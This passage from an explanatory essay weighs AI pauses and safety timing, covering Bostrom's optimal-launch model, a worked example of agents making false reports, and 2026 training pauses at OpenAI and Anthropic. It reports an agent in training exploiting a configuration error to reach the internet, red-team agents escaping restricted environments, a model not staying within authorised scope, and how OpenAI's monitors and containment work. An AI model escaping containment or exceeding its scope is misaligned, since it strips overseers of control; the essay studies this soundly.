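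A critic of the forecast replies that capabilities research will get slower to check. Once AI can reliably do a week's work, testing whether a new version is better will take week-long tasks, while many safety questions will still have short tests. Chen and colleagues' half-hour training runs support this for the failures we can already measure. But Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and they worry that safety will then improve more slowly than capability. The critic could be right about today's failures and Chen and colleagues about the later ones. In that case, AI would first speed up the safety research we need least help with.

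Barak proposes spending a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power on safety at all times, instead of using each new AI for safety before anything else. Suppose a company replaces its best model every six months. Devoting the first month of each model's working life to safety would give safety a sixth of the computing power. Spending a sixth throughout would use the same amount, and some of it could go to monitoring the model and repairing faults after customers start using it. The safety-first month would find more problems before release, but the company would have to keep the model away from its customers and its own capabilities researchers for that month while its competitors carried on.

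## Could the dangerous systems be delayed instead?

If the electricity company can't get a fix in time, it could keep its engineers in charge of the grid after month 18. Alternatively, developers everywhere could stop building stronger models for a while. People call both a pause, but they have different effects on a safety property that improves with capability.

### Stopping progress or holding back deployment

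Suppose every developer stops improving its models for a year, starting now, and the company hands over the controls a year later than planned, in month 30. The rate of false reports was falling only because models were improving, so it stays at 8% for that year and the default date moves from month 51 to month 63. The gap is still 33 months and the risk is still 12.7%, so the pause postpones the danger without reducing it.

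A pause can also make things worse. Today's agents would stay on sale, and the company's competitors already use them. If the company hands over the controls in month 18 anyway, the agents will make false reports 4.8% of the time instead of 1.7%, and the gap will grow to 45 months.

If developers continue their work and only the handover is delayed until month 30, the default date stays at month 51, so the gap shrinks to 21 months and the risk falls to 8.2%.

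Direct work changes the comparison. Suppose a research team can deliver a complete fix in month 24, six months too late for the original handover:

| What happens | Gap without direct work | Risk | Gap with a fix in month 24 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 33 months | 12.7% | 6 months | 2.5% |
| Progress stops for a year, handover in month 30 | 33 months | 12.7% | None | 0% |
| Progress stops for a year, handover in month 18 | 45 months | 17.0% | 6 months | 2.5% |
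| Progress continues, handover in month 30 | 21 months | 8.2% | None | 0% |

Stopping progress therefore helps with a property like this only if people keep working on it directly and the handover is postponed too. Holding back deployment helps even if nobody works on the property, because better models keep arriving while the company waits. It also leaves time for fixes that require a stronger model.

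But delaying a release does not change the internal deadline. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so a rule about releases would not have prevented it. A developer worried about its own tests has to pause them or the training, or isolate them better.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence if they could choose the date. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, which here means counting only the interests of people now alive, and not those of future generations, who might never exist if the launch goes wrong.

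From this standpoint, not building superintelligence is dangerous too, because everyone alive will then die of other causes. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligent medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

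He then lets the launch wait while safety research lowers the risk. If P(t) is the chance that a launch after t years kills everyone, a person can expect

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t))

more years of life. The first part covers the years before the launch. The second multiplies 1,400 by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it goes well.

Suppose safety research lowers the risk by a tenth of its current value each year. At a risk of 50%, waiting a year lowers it to 45%, which adds 70 years to expected life (5% of 1,400). A person also has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year, which subtracts 17.5 years, so waiting is better. At a risk of 5%, waiting gains seven years and loses 33, so it is better to launch at once. The gain and loss are equal at a risk of about 19%. Someone who counts only present people should therefore accept roughly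 a one in five chance of everyone dying, because once the risk is that low, most of them lose more than they gain by waiting.

These are some of Bostrom's results for the best time to wait:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
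| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

It makes sense to wait longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. If safety doesn't improve at all, waiting is never worthwhile at these levels of risk. A complete halt to AI research would create that situation if capability progress were the only thing making systems safer.

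In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use its help. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause before deployment is 3.6 months if the risk today is 5%, 9.4 months if it is 20% and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

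Some of these answers follow directly from the assumptions. The fast period ends 3.6 months in and the next one 1.3 years in, and in many of his scenarios the best launch date is exactly when one of these periods ends. The remaining risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, then by less than a quarter of what is left over the next five.

If people could also speed up AGI, many of Bostrom's scenarios favour doing so. With a risk of 20% today, the best plan in the five-year scenario is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. His motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause delays deployment while research continues on the finished system, so both routes to a fix stay open.

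A pause also does more harm if the world is dangerous in the meantime. If AI just short of AGI doubled the death rate, for example through new biological weapons, the best pause with a 20% initial risk would fall from 9.4 months to 3.6. A medical breakthrough without AGI would lengthen the best pause, since waiting would do less harm. Bostrom finds that choosing the launch date based on safety tests is better than fixing it in advance. In the five-year scenario, using the tests raises the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%.

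### Objections to counting only present people

The calculation leaves out people who would live later, and Bostrom says it does not by itself support any policy. He planned a companion analysis that counted future generations but set it aside. In earlier work, he showed that if future generations are counted, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Suppose the aim is only that humanity survives, and that the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, a figure chosen for illustration. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months. Ordinary deaths no longer count against delay, so waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI is below 1%.

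In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that the choice of standpoint determines the answer. The critic said that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another commenter wrote that living people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end.

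Bostrom replied that he thinks the person-affecting standpoint belongs in a more complex view but isn't the whole truth. He added that governments are closer to this standpoint than to valuing all possible future people equally, since they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on people alive now. The critic accepted that people care less about the distant future, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. The critic is right, because giving future people even a small weight can justify a much longer wait when the number of possible future people is large.

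The objection weakens the case for a *late* pause less than the case for a short one. If safety research is most productive once the dangerous system exists, time gained at that point is more valuable from either standpoint. The weak part of the case is Bostrom's assumption about how fast that research goes, because he chose the rates to illustrate his model.

### What companies delayed in 2026

No company had a finished AGI to study in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on their strongest models:

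| Company | What it delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks, reported on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
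| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, planned for November | At least six weeks |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company slowed it down in August because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) confirms that smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI used the smaller runs to see how models behaved before it restarted the biggest one.

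OpenAI spent the time mainly on containment and monitoring. Its engineers isolated programs that run code written by models, closed off internet connections and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors continuously scan the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the activity.

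The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, and OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays". A pause does the most good when safety work resumes before other work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so direct safety work resumed before much of the rest.

An earlier pause didn't prevent the next incident. In September an agent in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused training again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of its own agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, and some reached the live internet.

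OpenAI had kept a few connections open for tasks such as logging and checking identities. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, with no live internet access for its most advanced models. The exercise somewhat supports Bostrom's view that an advanced system can speed up the work of making it safe, at least when a clear test shows whether an attack succeeded.

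Outsiders could not fully check the result. METR and Redwood Research said in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

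GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of holding back a release while work continues. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited Astra as an example of the company holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards. Companies also restricted releases without stopping them, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest hacking features and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

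OpenAI has since tried to make such delays routine. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. By November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before release. This resembles Bostrom's rule that the date should depend on test results, though a company that reviews itself can decide that the results are good enough.

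Anthropic's delay in November concerned pre-training instead of reinforcement learning. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it would last until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to improve safety and alignment before training a stronger model.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities research to safety, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also repaired over 18,000 internal security weaknesses and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

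Six weeks is short compared with an exposure gap of years. In the grid example, handing over the controls six weeks later while progress continued would cut the risk only from 12.7% to 12.2%. The staff who changed jobs could matter more than the delay. If they doubled the speed of improvement, the risk would fall to 3.0%, though nobody has shown that about 100 more people would achieve that. The pauses at OpenAI were long enough to install and test known kinds of safeguard, which took days or weeks, but too short for an 18-month research project.

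### Who could slow everyone down?

A company that pauses alone may fall behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading company uses its own lead to take one. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, and it isn't clear who is ahead.

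*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so that a pause would be possible when people needed one, but it doesn't call for an immediate pause. Shengjia Zhao, a signatory, added that a pause would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

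Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. It proposed outside evaluators inside companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A joint pause was harder to arrange, because competitors that agree to slow down together might break competition law. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

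In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei asked for a law instead. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the article, gives two of the essay's proposals for slowing how AI improves itself. For roughly the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones, with limited exceptions for safety work, and a regulator could extend that period considerably. Companies also could not use any new model for capabilities research in the 14 days after its training ended, though they could use it for safety research. Both rules would give direct work a head start with the newest model, which a halt to all research would not. They would not directly protect customers, because companies could still sell the model.

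Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded by proposing instead to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it moved to the next level. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's level by how accurately it predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate this differently, so their results are hard to compare. OpenAI also didn't say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

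Some people suspect the motives of those who want to slow down. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. The journalist Reed Albergotti has argued that slower development would also help the laboratories' finances, because each new model costs far more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, though a broker also published a favourable rating that day. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but his company earns more when others build more. Neither side's financial interest is evidence of whether a delay would make AI safer.

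The US government has so far refused to require delays. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported the president's position on 29 September, days after he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Without a law, the delays depend on companies that can end them when they choose.

In a March 2026 post on Windows on Theory, Barak wrote that society's lack of preparation for AI is perhaps the best argument for a government pause. But he considered a pause impractical, and even if one were possible, he was "not confident that governments will use this time wisely". Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, an exemption for national security could push the work into secret military projects, and a pause that came too early could make people less willing to accept one later. Companies could also keep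 acquiring chips and improving their algorithms during the pause, then make a sudden jump when it ended.

Barak's doubt applies less to the pauses of 2026, because the companies that stopped training also knew what they needed to fix and had the staff to do it. A government could order the same companies to stop, but the pause would reduce the risk only if it also led them or someone else to do the safety work.
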